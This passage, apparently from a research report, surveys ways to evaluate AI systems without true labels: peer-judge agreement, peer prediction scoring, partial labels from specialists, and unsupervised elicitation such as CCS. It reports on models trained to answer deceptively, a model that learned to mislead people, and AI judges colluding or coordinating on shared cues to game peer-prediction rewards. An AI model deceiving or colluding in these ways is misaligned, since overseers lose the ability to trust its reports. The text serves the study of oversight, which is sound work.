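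Agreement can still be useful. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents wrote questions, answered them and graded one another. On two benchmarks with known answers, the agents' grades for one another closely tracked their true accuracy. On one of them, TruthfulQA, these grades tracked accuracy better than the agents' grades for themselves did. But the grades also depended on the order of the answers and on whether the graders could see who wrote them.

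Evaluators should also keep judges from seeing one another's opinions, because judges who see them may come to agree without any new evidence. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) proposes to measure this effect by comparing each judge's ratings with and without access to the others' opinions. Judges who work separately may still share training data and blind spots.

### Peer prediction

The judges discussed so far had no reason to lie. AI systems trained on how often they agree might learn to give the most popular answer instead of the best one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of paying two people when they describe a picture in the same words. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

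Peer prediction tries to reward people for what they know by measuring how well their answer helps to predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question. Another model, called the expert although it can be much weaker, estimates the probability that a third model would give the answer it gave, before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

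log P(third model's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(third model's answer).

In the example of the three judges who agree 82% of the time, before hearing from the first judge, the expert thinks a second judge is equally likely to say "harmed" or "not harmed". If the first says "harmed", the expert raises the probability that the second will say the same to 82%. The first judge then scores log(0.82/0.5) ≈ 0.49 if the second also says "harmed" and log(0.18/0.5) ≈ −1.02 if not. An honest judge averages 0.82 × 0.49 − 0.18 × 1.02 ≈ 0.22. A judge who tosses a coin averages −0.26, and one who always reports the opposite of what it believes averages −0.75.

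Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. Nobody then gains by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives higher rewards. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts, all from the same population.

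Qiu and colleagues explain the intuition with a geometry problem from the 1982 SAT, an American university admissions test. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and the question is how many times it turns. Most people say three, as did whoever set the problem, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while people who say three do not expect anyone to say four. A rule that favours people who can predict others' answers, but whose own answers others cannot predict, would find the right answer without anyone checking the geometry. It would also favour someone who correctly predicts that others will say three but answers the question at random, so Qiu and colleagues' method scores the answer itself.

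In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by training it to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. In another experiment, direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source's answer, so a lie lowers the source's score more. The models date from 2024 or earlier and mostly lied because the researchers had told them to, although peer prediction also worked on a model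 that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training.

Peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because models have more similar starting beliefs in scientific subjects. If so, peer prediction may be least reliable on fuzzy questions, where evaluators most need a substitute for labels.

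Qiu and colleagues do not claim to have solved collusion. In an experiment with four participants and an expert of similar size, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

Participants can also coordinate without talking to each other. If all the judges said "harmed" whenever a client's surname began with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and the expert knew this, they would always agree. With equal numbers of clients in each half, they would average log 2 ≈ 0.69, more than three times the honest score. The proof that honesty scores highest does not rule this out, because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on what they believe the answer is. More plausibly, judges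 might learn to rely on the agent's tone or the length of its explanations.

Honest judges who share mistakes are also a problem. The judges with 70% accuracy agree as often as those with 90%, so they also average 0.22. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that the information two participants' answers share is only a lower bound on the information each answer contains about the task. An answer may also contain the wrong kind of information. For example, how confident the agent sounded is information about the trajectory, but it may not show whether the client was harmed.

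*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that in the original version of peer prediction, from 2005, participants who all gave uninformative answers could earn at least as much as honest ones. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes that reward honesty when nobody can check the answers, and found little good evidence that they work on people. Many are so complicated that participants do not understand how to earn the reward. One of the more promising results comes from a trial with 1,284 people. Those who earned more for predicting what a group of excellent forecasters would say made significantly more accurate forecasts than people without such a reward.

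The same researchers used this scheme to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Governments would never see the results of the policies they rejected, just as a bank never sees how its client would have fared without the agent. Peer prediction could give a panel of accountants a reason to report honestly how they think the client would have fared, but it would not correct a mistaken opinion they all share.

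### When experts can only rule answers out

A specialist who cannot answer a question may still recognise a wrong answer. Suppose an AI overseer has to say whether a client's loss came mainly from tax, fees, insurance or market movements. A tax lawyer may not know the main cause but be certain that it wasn't tax. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from partial labels like this one.

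For each question, the evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A yes gives the evaluator a full label, while a no rules out one option, which was equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

Write A for the model's accuracy. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). The rate *x* at which the model picks ruled-out options is therefore, on average,

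x = (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = 1 − (K − 1)x.

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 8% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. The paper's formula uses how often the model avoids the ruled-out option, which is 92% here, and gives the same result, 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 76%.

Partial labels contain less information, so the evaluator needs more of them. To match the precision of *n* full labels takes

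n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

partial ones. For the model with 76% accuracy, this is about 3.6 times as many. With 1,000 partial labels, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with less than 3 for 1,000 full ones. The evaluator can combine both kinds. With four options, about a quarter of the specialists' answers will be full labels.

The option to rule out must be chosen at random. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 76%. If specialists always ruled out the most obviously wrong option and the model never chose it, the estimated accuracy would be 100%. If they always ruled out the most tempting wrong option and all of the model's mistakes were of that kind, the model would choose the ruled-out option 24% of the time, and the estimated accuracy would be 28%.

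Specialists' mistakes can also lower the estimate. Suppose 2% of the options they rule out are actually correct, and the model is as accurate on these questions as on the others. The model then picks ruled-out options at a rate of 0.98 × 8% + 0.02 × 76% ≈ 9.4%, which lowers the estimate to 72%. Each mistake has a larger effect when there are more options, because the evaluator multiplies the rate by K − 1.

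Unlike estimates based on agreement, estimates from partial labels stay correct even if several AI models make the same mistakes. But partial labels require a list of options that contains the right answer, and someone who can reliably reject each of the wrong ones. They don't help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent harmed the client, because anyone who can rule out one answer already knows the other is right.

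### Drawing out what a model knows without labels

A model may have learned the right answers even if people do not know them. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to extract these answers without using any correct labels. Most methods search for answers that are consistent with each other or easy to predict from each other.

In Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), for example, researchers append "true" to one copy of each statement and "false" to another, then record the model's activations for both. CCS searches the activations for a pattern that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth should produce such a pattern, since a claim and its denial cannot both be true. In another method, bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, and researchers show it those labels while it labels more, repeating this several times.

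Consistency alone does not identify the truth, however. A pattern that represents what a professor believes would also give opposite scores to a claim and its denial. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how much this matters. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They presented the methods with three kinds of difficulty, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

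**Misleading features.** In one test, the methods had to choose the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. When the researchers added that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy mostly changed by less than 5 points when they added unusual punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing or right-wing than by whether they were correct.

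**Unbalanced data.** Real failures are often rare, so a developer may have to train an overseer on data that contain almost none. Canavan and colleagues tested how well the methods tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training scored above 0.75. It did not use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it, but it scored 0.87 with the larger model and only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt. On mathematics problems, CCS did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all of them were right.

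**Unanswerable questions.** The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% if the method treated both kinds of question alike, and close to 100% if it was uncertain only about politics. Every method scored below 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In a summary of the paper, Canavan and colleagues add that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

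Combining several methods helped only some of the time. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong methods or methods that retrain the whole model, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models or improved methods might do better. Mixing mathematics with politics is also artificial, and some methods only learned to tell the two subjects apart.

Canavan and colleagues found these failures only because they had true labels for the test questions. The labels also helped some methods. CCS finds a pattern that separates two groups of statements but does not identify which group is true, much as agreement alone does not distinguish judges who are 90% accurate from judges who are 10% accurate. The researchers chose which group to count as true by checking which choice better matched the true labels. They also used activations from the model layer where CCS had worked best on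 the original mathematics problems.

A developer using such a method to look for harm that people cannot recognise would have none of this help. If the method had learned to detect whether the finance agent sounded confident, it could miss the harm to clients even though its verdicts were consistent with one another and agreed with those of other AI judges.
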